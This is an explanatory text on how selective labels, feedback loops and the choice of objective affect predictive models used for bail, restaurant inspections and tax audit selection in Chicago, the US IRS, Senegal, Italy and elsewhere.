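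Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90. The strict judge releases 70, of whom ten miss their court date. An analyst takes the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and removes the 20 the model scored as riskiest. If only six of the remaining 70 missed their court date, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The analyst doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because all 70 were released. The comparison works only if the two groups of defendants are alike, and it provides no evidence about the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

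*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) also used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In its simulation, releasing defendants by predicted risk could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These estimates assume that courts follow the rule, but judges may not.

Statistical corrections for missing labels usually assume that every kind of case had some chance of being selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption is rarely reasonable. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there is no record of what such defendants do after release. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when the judge knows more than the algorithm, the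 data determine only a range of possible values for certain measures of error, much like the 11% to 100% above. To get a single figure, the paper has to assume that the files explain who received a label and that every kind of person had a chance of receiving one.

### Chicago's restaurant inspections

Some labels exist for every case but record an official's judgement. Chicago's health department has about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 food establishments, and in 2014 the city tested a model to decide which to visit first. According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in their normal order during September and October and found critical violations, such as food at unsafe temperatures, in 258 of them. Analysts then re-sorted the same visits by the model's score. The inspectors had found 141 of the 258 (55%) in the first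 half of the period. In the model's order, they would have found 178 (69%) in that half, and they would have found violations about seven and a half days earlier on average. The City of Chicago (2015) announced the following July that the department was using the model to set its priorities because of these findings.

Chicago published its model's code and data, so outsiders could check them. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, found that the strongest predictors described the inspector rather than the restaurant. To protect inspectors' identities, the city had sorted them into six groups, and the model used the group that made a restaurant's last visit as a predictor. One group issued critical citations on 40.6% of visits and another on 2.4%. A last visit from the first of these groups rather than the second multiplied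 a restaurant's predicted odds of a violation by about 17, while a critical violation at the last visit multiplied them by 1.5.

As a result, the model's first 234 visits included all 99 restaurants last visited by the group of inspectors with the most citations. Those restaurants may have been riskier, or their inspectors may have been stricter. Kannan and colleagues couldn't tell which, though studies elsewhere have found that inspectors vary widely. A held-out test can't settle the question either, because a model that has only learned which inspectors are strict will still predict citations well if those inspectors tend to return to the same restaurants. Tax auditors' findings and decisions to place children in foster care raise the same doubt when agencies use them as labels.

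Restaurants can't choose their inspectors, so Kannan and colleagues recommended removing the inspector groups from the model. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) found that the groups also led to geographic disparities in who benefited from earlier detection. Changing how the city used the scores to schedule visits gave better results than changing how it trained the model.

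The city's simulation also assumed that a restaurant with a violation on one day would have had it on any other day in the two months. Kannan and colleagues examined 8,783 inspections of the 51 most common restaurant chains and found that two temperature-related violations became more common as the monthly average temperature rose. An inspector who found warm food in early September might have found nothing wrong in late October. Results also varied widely around the average of seven and a half days, and the model's order would have delayed the discovery of some violations.

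If the model caught problems earlier, complaints about them should have become rarer, and inspections prompted by complaints should have found violations no more often than before. After 2015, however, citation rates rose in both routine and complaint inspections. Kannan and colleagues suggested that inspectors might have become stricter or that the mix of restaurants might have changed. City staff attributed the rise to changes they had made after feedback from the state health department. The before-and-after figures therefore can't show whether the model helped.

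Even a reliable rise in citations would be hard to interpret, since inspections are meant to make violations rarer. The share of inspections that find violations also depends on how many places an agency selects. Between November 2016 and March 2017, Chicago tried a separate system that used Google users' searches and locations to flag restaurants. Inspectors found violations at 52.3% of the places it flagged, against 22.7% in routine inspections, but it led to only 132 visits, compared with 9,495 routine inspections.

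### When behaviour changes after launch

Although Chicago's inspectors didn't see the scores, Kannan and colleagues suggest that an inspector who finds a restaurant early in the schedule may guess that the model rated it as risky and look harder. The extra citations would make the model look more accurate. The people being scored may also react, as Colombia's poverty score showed. A test on files from before the launch can't include either reaction.

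Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, calculate the extra error that arises when predictions affect outcomes directly. A model trained on data collected while an old model was in use makes extra errors once a new model replaces the old one. These errors grow with the strength of the effect and the gap between the old and new predictions. If each point of score changes the outcome by half a point, and the new scores differ from the old ones by 20 points, the extra error is 10 points. It is zero only if predictions have no effect or the two models make the same predictions.

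An agency can avoid part of the problem by asking for a forecast of the outcome under each action it might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. If distancing always works, and cases always surge without it, no single number can be right, as with the restaurants' cut-off. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is right whatever the officials do. For the tenants, the equivalent forecast is a 50% risk of eviction without a caseworker and 20% with one.

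A forecast of the risk with and without an action stays correct if it affects outcomes only through the action. That condition fails if tenants give up looking for money when they hear their score. The agency can also check only half of the forecast for each case, because it sees the outcome either with the action or without it. Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can therefore favor dishonest ones. Suppose the true risk of harm is 40% with the action and 95% without it. If a forecaster reports both risks honestly, the agency acts, and the expected squared error is 0.24. If the forecaster reports the 95% correctly but claims that the action would raise the risk to 100%, the agency does nothing and never tests that claim. The expected squared error is then about 0.05.

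Boeken and colleagues prove that no standard scoring rule can prevent this kind of problem in general. One of their remedies is to pay forecasters partly according to how well things turn out for the agency.

### What past data can reveal about a prediction's effect

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied when past records can be used to learn how scores affected people. Like Kim and Perdomo, they assumed that people's features are fixed. The usual obstacle is also the same, because records from a fixed rule show only one prediction for each kind of person.

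In the tenant example, 20% of flagged tenants and 10% of the others have lost their homes after a year of the successful programme. The city would have the same records if caseworkers had no effect and the flagged tenants' risk had been 20% without them. If the city uses a cut-off to send a caseworker to every flagged tenant and to nobody else, collecting more years of data under the same rule will not show which explanation is right.

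Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which past data can separate them:

- The scores were partly random, so similar people received different predictions.
- The model was more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes. If scores zigzag with a tenant's age while the underlying risk changes gradually, any matching zigzag in evictions must come from the scores.
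- The model gave a few distinct outputs, such as "high" and "low", while the underlying risk changes smoothly. A sudden drop in evictions at the cut-off is then the effect of the prediction.

The last of these may help agencies with cut-offs, but the drop measures the effect only on people close to the cut-off. Every tenant with a score of 95% had a caseworker, so the city would have to assume that caseworkers help these tenants as much as they help tenants with a score of 70%. The zigzag method also fails if the true risk is as irregular as the model.

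All three methods require the agency to have recorded each person's prediction at the time. An agency that overwrites its scores whenever it retrains can't recover the old ones from outcomes and features alone, even if they were partly random.

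## What do tax audit models learn from the audits they choose?

A tax agency learns whether a return was wrong only by auditing it, so it has selective labels, like the city that inspects wiring only in flagged homes. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about one in 200 individual returns for tax year 2014. About one in 50 of those audits was random, and a rule, a score or a person picked the returns for the rest. Researchers have used random audits to find out what the others miss.

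### How the IRS chooses returns

Since 1969 the IRS has scored returns with a formula called the Discriminant Index Function, or DIF. Its designers took returns whose correct tax they knew and looked for the combination of entries that best separated the wrong returns from the right ones. The known cases come from the National Research Program, which audits a random sample of returns almost line by line and samples some kinds of taxpayer more heavily than others. Between 2010 and 2014 it covered roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year. Because the sample is chosen without using DIF scores, it includes returns that DIF would never have selected.

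DIF accounted for only about 29% of the audits that field examiners for small businesses and the self-employed closed in fiscal year 2023, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS. Other audits start with fixed rules, tips, or programmes that look for a single problem, such as a wrongly claimed credit.

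The newer models that TIGTA reviewed use no audit results in training. The IRS trains them on newly filed returns, and they learn how the lines of a return usually relate to one another. For each line, a model calculates an expected amount and compares it with the reported amount, and a large gap produces a high risk score. For example, if cafés with sales of $300,000 usually report about $100,000 in supplies, a café with the same sales and $200,000 in supplies would get a high score on that line.

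| Model | Returns it covers | Use at the time of TIGTA's review | What audits had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1040 classification | Individual returns that DIF has already selected | Suggests three issues for the examiner to look at | The IRS compared it with manual screening in a pilot |
| Form 1040 selection | Individual returns | Pilot only | More tax per examiner hour, but a higher no-change rate |
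| Line Anomaly Recommender | Corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets | Finds cases for new examiners | The IRS had no separate results for its cases |
| Large Partnership Compliance | The largest partnerships | Had led to 82 audits by April 2024 | None had closed |

The IRS had practical reasons for not waiting for audit results. It last ran the classification model on 2021 returns in February 2023, when the earliest audits of those returns were only four months old. Audits of the corporations took more than a year on average, and managers said that large partnerships change their behaviour continuously.

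Training on every return also avoids selective labels, because the model doesn't depend on whom the IRS chose to audit in the past. But such a model measures how unusual a return is, not whether it is wrong. If nearly every plumber left out a fifth of his cash income, the model would treat the reduced figure as normal, and an honest plumber with an odd year would look riskier than the rest.

Only an audit can separate the two, so TIGTA advised the IRS to feed audit results back into the models. If the model recommends an issue and audits of it repeatedly lead to no extra tax, the IRS should stop recommending it. If examiners keep finding errors that the model missed, the IRS should update the model to detect them. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance.

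This advice is sound for choosing issues within a return, because examiners can ignore the model's three suggestions and add their own, so the files contain some evidence about what the model overlooks. It is riskier for choosing returns, because examiners can't add issues to returns the IRS never opens, and results from opened returns can't correct a mistake about the others. After the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended better testing in 2023, the IRS took a step towards checking for such mistakes by starting to review a sample of partnership returns that its model had rated as having no risk.

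### Two groups of taxpayers

A small example shows how an agency that trains its model on its own audit results can stay wrong indefinitely. Suppose it can audit 1,000 returns a year from two large groups of taxpayers. In group A, 20% of returns understate the tax owed, and in group B 30% do. The agency's old files contain 200 audits of group A, which found 40 evaders, and only 20 audits of group B, which found three. A model trained on these files estimates the evasion rate at 20% for A and 15% for B. The audits were all accurate, but 20 random audits of a group in which 30% evade will find three or fewer evaders about one time in nine.

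The model ranks A above B, so the agency sends all 1,000 of its annual audits to A. The model predicts 200 detections and the examiners find about 200. Auditing 1,000 members of group B instead would have found about 300, so the agency misses about 100 detections a year. After ten years it has 10,200 audits of group A and the same 20 audits of group B. The model's estimate for A is now very precise and its forecasts have been right every year, but it still estimates B's detection rate at 15%.

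The loop only preserves estimates that are too low, because the agency audits the groups with high estimates and soon finds out if it has overestimated them. Suppose the old audits had happened to find nine evaders among the 20 returns from group B, which would put B at 45%. The agency would then send its 1,000 audits there, find about 300 evaders, and lower the estimate to about 30%, the correct rate.

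A random sample corrects both kinds of error. If it included 100 returns from group B, examiners would find about 30 evaders, and the estimate would rise to 33 out of 120, or 27.5%. This is well above A's 20%, so the agency would switch to B. The same reasoning supports planned exploration, in which an agency acts on some cases that its model would not pick.

In the example, audits change only what the agency knows. Real audits also change taxpayers' behaviour. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally make people report more in later years, while audits by mail sometimes make them report less. If face-to-face audits pushed group A's evasion rate below 15%, the model would eventually send examiners to group B, and the agency would discover its error by luck. If mail audits pushed A's rate up to 25%, the agency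 would find more evaders in A each year and the model would appear to be improving.

### What the no-change rate measures

The IRS judges its selection methods mainly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without altering the tax owed. This rate is useful because a no-change audit takes up an examiner's time and puts a compliant taxpayer through weeks or months of paperwork. In an earlier review, TIGTA found that nearly half of the corporate audits chosen by one older scoring system and closed between fiscal years 2015 and 2018 ended with no change.

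The no-change rate is one minus precision, so it covers only the returns that the agency audited. In the two-group example, it is 80% every year. The agency could cut it to 75% by choosing better within group A and report progress, even though random audits of group B would have cut it to 70%.

No-change rates for recent years also tend to look too high. IRS managers told TIGTA that no-change audits close sooner than others. Suppose the IRS audits 100 returns. Forty end with no change, all within a year. The other 60 end with more tax, but only 20 of them close within a year. The no-change rate is 67% after one year and 40% once every case has closed. Many audits of large corporations and partnerships for 2018 and 2019 were still open when TIGTA compiled its figures.

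Mail audits distort the no-change rate in the other direction. If a taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS treats the silence as an admission and disallows the claim, so the audit counts as a change even though nobody has established that the return was wrong. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of mail audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. In up to 75% of those audits, the IRS found against the taxpayer because of no reply, an inadequate reply or undeliverable mail. A model could therefore lower its no-change rate by selecting people who have recently moved and may not receive the letter.

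The rate, which is the IRS's usual measure, also leaves out how much tax each audit recovers and whether audits persuade anyone to report more honestly. Yet under IRS policy, the main purpose of selecting returns is voluntary compliance. The pilot of the Form 1040 selection model showed that its choices would bring in more tax per hour of examiner time but also produce more no-change audits. Managers had not decided whether to use the model.

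TIGTA also concluded that the IRS could not readily show that its AI models improve on earlier methods. Before launch, the agency had tested the two individual models in pilots with random samples and control groups, and had tested others against old audit results. It had no process for measuring the models after launch. Testing against old audits favours models that resemble the old method, because only the returns that method selected have audit results. The IRS estimates that the classification model could bring in about $26 million in extra tax a year. That estimate comes from moving 14 employees from screening returns to auditing them, so it isn't evidence that the model suggests better issues. Testing directly whether the models are an improvement would require the old and new methods to choose cases side by side, as tax inspectors and an algorithm did in an experiment in Senegal.

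### Income, and the difference between likely and large

Black and colleagues worked with the Treasury and the IRS to test selection models on about 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained each model on three-quarters of the returns and tested it on the rest. Because every test return had been audited, the researchers could see what auditing each model's picks would have found, even for returns that the IRS would never have chosen.

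Among returns drawn at random for audit, the share that understated tax by more than $200 rose fairly steadily with income, and the largest errors were in the top tenth. Yet in the IRS's ordinary audits for 2014, people with the lowest incomes faced a higher audit rate than any other group except those earning close to $1 million. The IRS could not have found this mismatch from its ordinary audits alone.

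More accurate models moved audits down the income scale. The researchers had expected the opposite, suspecting at first that the older, simpler models were to blame. The table gives the results when each method chooses about 1.1 million returns a year, the IRS's average at the time.

| Method | What it ranks by | No-change rate | Tax found | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis, similar to DIF | Chance of an error | 12.8% | $6.1 billion | $0.21 billion |
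| Random forest | Chance of an error | 3.5% | $3.1 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Expected size of the error | 23.3% | $10.2 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Perfect knowledge | Actual size of the error | 0% | $29.4 billion | $0.33 billion |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees and can capture more complicated patterns than discriminant analysis. When it ranked returns by the chance of an error, it had by far the lowest no-change rate of the three real models but found the least tax. It chose taxpayers almost entirely from the lower-middle and middle of the income range, and none from the top fifth.

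Suppose one tax return has a 95% chance of a $500 error and another has a 40% chance of a $50,000 error. A model that ranks returns by the chance of an error chooses the first, from which the IRS can expect to recover $475. A model that ranks them by the expected size of the error chooses the second, from which the IRS can expect $20,000 but will recover nothing 60% of the time. Errors on low-income returns tend to be small and easy to predict, so a model that predicts errors better selects more of those returns. When Black and colleagues kept the same type of model and data and changed only what the model predicted, audits found more than three times as much tax and shifted towards people with high incomes.

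They also tried the standard technical fixes for unfair models, which constrain error rates to be equal across groups during training. Requiring an equal chance of detection for misreporters at every income level cut the tax found from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion, and the audits still missed the top of the income range. Changing the objective improved fairness more than any of these constraints, and it raised revenue.

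The advantage depends on the IRS having enough money. Audits of the highest earners, which often require an in-person examiner, cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. Black and colleagues gave each model a budget of $125 million, about what they estimated the IRS was spending, and ranked returns by expected tax per dollar of cost. Nearly all of the audits then went to people with low incomes. This calculation probably overstates the return on cheap audits, because it combines the tax that examiners found by going through returns almost line by line with the average cost of ordinary audits, which for low earners are mostly done by letter.

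Research that tracks audit costs and revenue more closely points the other way. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) uses the IRS's internal accounts and enforcement logs to estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half. The two results can both be right, because these figures are averages for whole income groups, while the budget exercise picks out the most profitable returns in each.

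Earlier research that Black and colleagues cite found that random audits miss some evasion by high earners, so the true gap between income groups is probably wider than those audits indicate.

### Race and the choice of objective

The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to select returns for audit, but Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers in 2014. They analysed about 148 million returns and 780,000 ordinary audits, and estimated the chance that each filer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood.

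The range comes from two ways of using those estimates. One counts a filer with a 70% chance of being Black as seven-tenths of a Black taxpayer. It gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, and tends to understate the gap because it mixes the groups. The other fits a straight line to audit rates against the estimated chance of being Black and compares the line's two ends. It tends to overstate the gap because people whose names and addresses are more typical of Black Americans face more audits whatever their own race. Elzayn and colleagues confirmed both tendencies with North Carolina voter records, in which people state their race.

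Around 70% of the racial gap in audit rates came from differences among people who claimed the EITC. Black claimants were audited more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. Only about a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people.

To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues tested different selection rules on EITC claimants who had been randomly audited. Each rule selected 1.45% of them, the actual audit rate for claimants in 2014.

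| Rule for choosing among EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average tax underreported on audited returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% | — |
| Highest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Highest actual overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Highest predicted underreporting of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
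| Highest actual underreporting of all tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Changing the objective from overclaimed credits to all underreported tax reverses the racial disparity in audits, even with the same kind of model and the same data. Targeting overclaimed credits mostly finds people who wrongly claimed a child. Black claimants made this error more often, which Elzayn and colleagues link partly to lower marriage rates and to rules that stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. Targeting all underreported tax mostly finds people with business income who reported so little of it that they appeared poor enough for the credit. The largest underreporters in this group were disproportionately not Black.

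The IRS keeps its selection methods secret, so the evidence that it was targeting overclaimed credits is indirect, though strong. According to public documents, the program that chose about three-quarters of the EITC audits had that aim, and a simulated rule designed for it produces nearly the same audit rates as the real one. The aim alone doesn't explain the full audit rate for Black claimants. A rule with perfect knowledge of overclaims would audit them at 2.31%, while the rule that relies on predictions reaches 2.84%. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the available data, such as custody records, may predict errors less well for some groups than for others.

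This disparity results from a policy choice and would exist without any feedback loop. The credit's high audit rate goes back to a 1997 agreement in which Congress kept the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. But retraining on the resulting audits would tend to entrench that choice. Only 3% of the returns that a credit-focused rule selects have substantial business income, so its audits would confirm thousands of errors about children and produce little evidence about hidden earnings.

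The IRS spends about $370 to audit a claimant with substantial business income and $23 to audit any other claimant. A rule aimed at all underreported tax would pick returns with business income 93% of the time, so its average audit would cost about $345, ten times as much as under the credit rule. If the number of audits is fixed, each one would cost about $310 more and find about $4,200 more tax, an excellent return. If the budget is fixed, $100,000 pays for about 290 of these audits, which find roughly $2.9 million, or nearly 3,000 credit audits, which find roughly $18 million. The fixed-budget comparison again assumes that an audit by letter finds as much as a line-by-line audit, so the true difference must be smaller. Even so, it explains why an agency short of money would keep sending letters to claimants.

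### Fewer auditors, fewer labels

The IRS has had less money and fewer staff since 2025. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials said that with fewer enforcement staff the IRS will carry out fewer audits, and so will have less data on how audits turn out. It may then lack the data to train new models, or to retrain old ones when a change in tax law changes how people behave. One official said the IRS might never deploy a model for ranking returns because it may no longer have the staff to audit the returns the model selects. The research unit that supports AI across the agency had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about a tenth of the unit's staff.

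The loss will probably be worst where labels are already scarcest. The IRS had planned to raise its audit rate for large partnerships from 0.1% to 1% by tax year 2026, which would have given the partnership model far more than 82 cases to learn from. In 2025, however, TIGTA judged that the expansion was unlikely. Random audits are at risk too, since they take longer than most ordinary audits and need the same examiners.

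Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*, cites TIGTA's finding that the number of employees is in line with historical levels, but that the cuts came quickly and took many experienced people. That loss matters for targeting models because the quality of an audit label depends on the examiner who produced it. Tax receipts can't show whether the IRS is auditing the right people, because they grow with wages and profits either way. Cohn (2026), in *IRS tax revenue reaches record high, but enforcement fell*, reported that receipts reached a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal year 2025 while enforcement fell, but that total isn't adjusted for inflation.

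In 2025 TIGTA found that the IRS lacked processes to measure how well its most consequential AI systems perform once they are in use, which the agency's manual on AI governance calls for. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that TIGTA examined five of these systems in September 2026 and found that four had no documents showing how staff had tested the data. Officials said they had done the checks but had not prioritised documenting them. The IRS agreed to standardise the checks and said it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems in use as of November 2026.

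## Do models choose better tax audits than inspectors?

In Senegal, tax inspectors and an algorithm each chose roughly half of the planned audits for the 2018, 2019 and 2020 programmes. The inspectors did better. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

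### How the Senegal experiment worked

Until 2018, inspectors chose every tax audit in Senegal. They used rules of thumb, such as avoiding small firms and firms that had recently been audited, but no formula. An inspector may know that a shop is much busier than its tax returns suggest, which no database would show. But an inspector who is free to choose can also spare a friend or harass a rival. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr registered a trial to find out whether inspectors or a formula would detect more evasion (*Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, 2019).

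The algorithm in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022, an early draft) gave each firm points on ten indicators. Four were discrepancies, such as declared sales that were too low to fit the firm's customs records or government contracts. Six were anomalies, such as a much lower profit margin than similar firms reported. The researchers chose the weights themselves, giving discrepancies more weight because an odd profit margin may only mean a bad year. They then added up the points over four years.

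The score used simple indicators rather than machine learning because the tax administration had digitised few past audit results, and so that inspectors could understand it. An early random forest had predicted past evasion about as well as the simple indicators.

Senegal has full audits, in which a team visits the firm and may ask for documents for up to a year, and desk audits, which one inspector does from the office. Inspectors chose half of the full audits and the algorithm chose the other half. For desk audits, the researchers also drew about a tenth of the cases at random. The experiment did not change the inspectors' pay or career incentives, so they could put more effort into some cases than others. They knew which cases they had not chosen, because their spreadsheets marked these as "New methods", but they could not tell the algorithm's cases from the random ones.

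The inspectors chose firms that reported 50–80% more revenue than the algorithm's picks, and they almost never selected firms that declared less than 16 million CFA francs a year (about €25,000). The algorithm treated very low declared sales as a warning sign.

### Audits that never took place

The 2022 draft counts how many of the planned full audits inspectors started.

| Programme | Inspectors' choices started | Algorithm's choices started |
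|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 124 of 149 (83%) | 102 of 159 (64%) |
| 2019 | 115 of 198 (58%) | 65 of 144 (45%) |
| 2020 | 65 of 186 (35%) | 31 of 148 (21%) |
| All three | 304 of 533 (57%) | 198 of 451 (44%) |

These counts come from incomplete records, and the later paper's gap of 17 points is somewhat larger. Neither a staff shortage nor firm size can be the whole explanation, because inspectors started 419 full audits outside the programme over the same period, and the gap remained among firms of nearly every size. The IGC, an economics research centre, concludes that the main bottleneck in Senegal was carrying out the audits.

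This complicates the comparison of evasion, because the experiment has selective labels of its own. Nobody knows what the algorithm's 253 unopened full audits would have found. The results overstate the algorithm's performance if inspectors opened only its most promising cases, and understate it if they put less effort into the cases they opened. In the 2019 programme, inspectors spent an average of 41 days on their own cases and 19 on the algorithm's. An earlier seminar abstract by Brockmeyer presents the algorithm's audits as faster and less demanding of staff, but the shorter time could also mean that inspectors gave up sooner or that smaller firms take less time to audit.

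Suppose each method selects 100 firms, and inspectors audit 57 of their own choices and 40 of the algorithm's. If every audit found the same amount, the algorithm's selections would bring in 30% less because fewer were audited. If the 47% shortfall counts audits that never happened as finding nothing, each completed audit of the algorithm's choices found about 24% less than one of the inspectors' choices. If the 47% compares only completed audits, the algorithm's selections found about 63% less in total. In both cases, missing audits explain only part of the gap.

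The size of the gap is also uncertain because the estimate has changed between versions. The 2022 draft found no significant difference in the money found per audit. In an earlier abstract of the 2025 paper, Bachas and colleagues reported that the algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion, then revised this to 47%. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), reviewing *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* for the World Bank, re-ran the code and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it can't show whether the comparison is fair. The direction is more reliable than the size, since the algorithm did not detect significantly more evasion overall in any version.

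### Why the inspectors did better

Bachas and colleagues consider their results consistent with inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. The draft has some evidence on the last of these. Only about 28% of taxpayers had third-party records, such as customs data, that the algorithm could check their returns against. The algorithm's audits were more likely than the inspectors' to uncover evasion among firms with such records, and less likely among firms without them.

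Inspectors could not tell randomly selected cases from the algorithm's, so their attitudes can't easily have distorted a comparison between the two. Among the desk audits that inspectors started, the algorithm's cases were about 8 percentage points less likely than the inspectors' own to end in a tax adjustment, while random cases were about 15 points less likely. So the algorithm's score seems to have contained some useful information, though less than the inspectors had. Bachas and colleagues also estimate that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, which suggests that the algorithm's simple formula was not the main problem.

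The algorithm had no effect on corruption, possibly because it changed which firms were audited but not who audited them. Inspectors still sent the firm a first estimate of what it owed, heard its objections and usually reduced the bill, so a dishonest inspector had the same chance to ask for a bribe. According to the IGC, firms also rated audits chosen by the algorithm less positively.

Algorithms do better at some other tasks. *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026) found that an algorithm was better than officials at valuing property for tax in Dakar, Senegal's capital. Valuation depends largely on visible features, such as a building's size and location, whereas tax evaders hide what an auditor needs to find. In Peru, however, managers did better than an algorithm at assigning cases to analysts in an experiment at the environmental enforcement agency. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat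 Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports that timely completion was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm assigned the cases.

### What Italian tax records suggest

Research on Italy is much more favourable to models. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining public policies with machine learning*, studied sole proprietors, people who run a business with no separate legal identity. They had about 19 million tax returns for 2007 to 2012 and trained random forests on the results of 257,701 audits. They estimate that replacing the 10% least promising audits with the model's choices would raise detected evasion by up to 39%.

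The money the tax agency actually recovers would rise less, by 29%. About 7% of audited taxpayers appeal, and another 37% neither pay nor appeal in time. Battaglini and colleagues cautiously count nothing as recovered in these cases or when a taxpayer pays only part of the bill.

The best-supported finding is that the model can spot unproductive audits. These audits took place, so their outcomes are known. The 10% that the model ranked lowest accounted for only 3.1% of the detected evasion.

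Finding better replacements for the inspectors' choices is harder, because the agency audits only about 2% of returns and no one knows what audits of the rest would have found. Battaglini and colleagues choose replacements from returns that the agency audited later, which is possible because Italy has five years to audit a return. If the agency passes over a return in 2010 and audits it in 2012, the result shows roughly what a 2010 audit would have found, since the return itself hasn't changed.

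Suppose 100 audits find €100 in total. The ten worst find about €3. To raise the total to €139, the ten audits that replace them must find about €42, more than four times what ten average audits find. In a more cautious calculation, Battaglini and colleagues assume that the replacements would be only average. Detected evasion then rises by 6.5% and recovered evasion by 7.4%.

The larger estimate comes from a simulation in which the model chooses only from returns that officials eventually audited. In 2010, officials don't know which returns they will audit in 2012, so the simulation benefits from their later judgement as well as the model's. Battaglini and colleagues reply that officials are unlikely to postpone promising audits on purpose, because the business might go bankrupt first, and that late audits find about as much as others. This is good evidence that late audits resemble early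 ones, but much weaker evidence about the great majority of returns, which the agency never audits. Some of the gain may also be offset later, because an audit moved forward to 2010 is no longer available in 2012.

The simulation also assumes that inspectors would pursue the model's cases as diligently as their own. In the Senegal experiment, inspectors carried out a smaller share of the algorithm's full audits than of their own. If the same relative gap applied in Italy, the 39% gain would fall to about 29%. That is still large, so skipped audits alone can't explain why the two studies disagree.

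Differences between the settings probably explain more. Italy had hundreds of thousands of past audits to learn from, while Senegal had few in digital form. The Italian proposal also keeps 90% of the officials' choices and removes those the model rates worst, so it uses the officials' knowledge as well as the model's predictions. In Senegal, the algorithm selected its half of the audit programme without input from inspectors.

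Better prediction may not bring in more tax. The IGC describes research from an Indian state in which machine learning accurately identified "ghost firms" but did not necessarily improve enforcement, because the models' labels did not correspond closely to violations officials could legally act on.

### Audits and later tax returns

The comparisons so far count only the money that an audit finds, not its effect on what the taxpayer reports in later years. Researchers can measure that effect by comparing people whom the agency audited at random with similar people whom it did not audit.

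Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers and published it in 2011 as *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* The tax agency audited a random half of them and deliberately left the others alone. The next year, people who had been audited reported more of the income that only they could declare, such as business profits. Audits had no effect on income that employers and banks reported directly to the agency, where there had been almost no evasion.

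Advani, Elming and Shaw studied about 53,000 random audits of British taxpayers in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, published in 2023. Audits raised reported tax for at least five years, and the extra revenue was about one and a half times what the audits themselves found. Only people whose returns had contained errors responded. The effect lasted longer for stable income than for income that varies from year to year. Advani, Elming and Shaw think this is because the agency can use what it learned in an audit to check later returns. A much lower pension figure the next year looks suspicious, but last year's business profits are a poor guide to this year's.

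The effect is even larger in the United States. Boning and colleagues found that each dollar spent on audits initially brought in $2.17 on average. Using random audits, they estimated that later tax payments add at least three times the initial revenue. A measure based only on detected evasion would therefore miss about 60% of the revenue in Britain and at least three-quarters in the United States.

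A model that misses this revenue can still choose the right people to audit. If every audit raised later payments by the same multiple of what it found, counting those payments would not change the ranking. Boning and colleagues found that the later effect was fairly similar across income groups, so counting it does not overturn their comparison of rich and poor taxpayers. The ranking changes when later effects differ between people whose audits find similar amounts, as in this invented example.

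| Taxpayer | Tax found by the audit | Change in tax paid later | Cost of the audit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market trader with irregular income | £3,000 | +£500 | £1,000 | £2,500 |
| Landlord with steady rents | £2,000 | +£3,000 | £1,000 | £4,000 |
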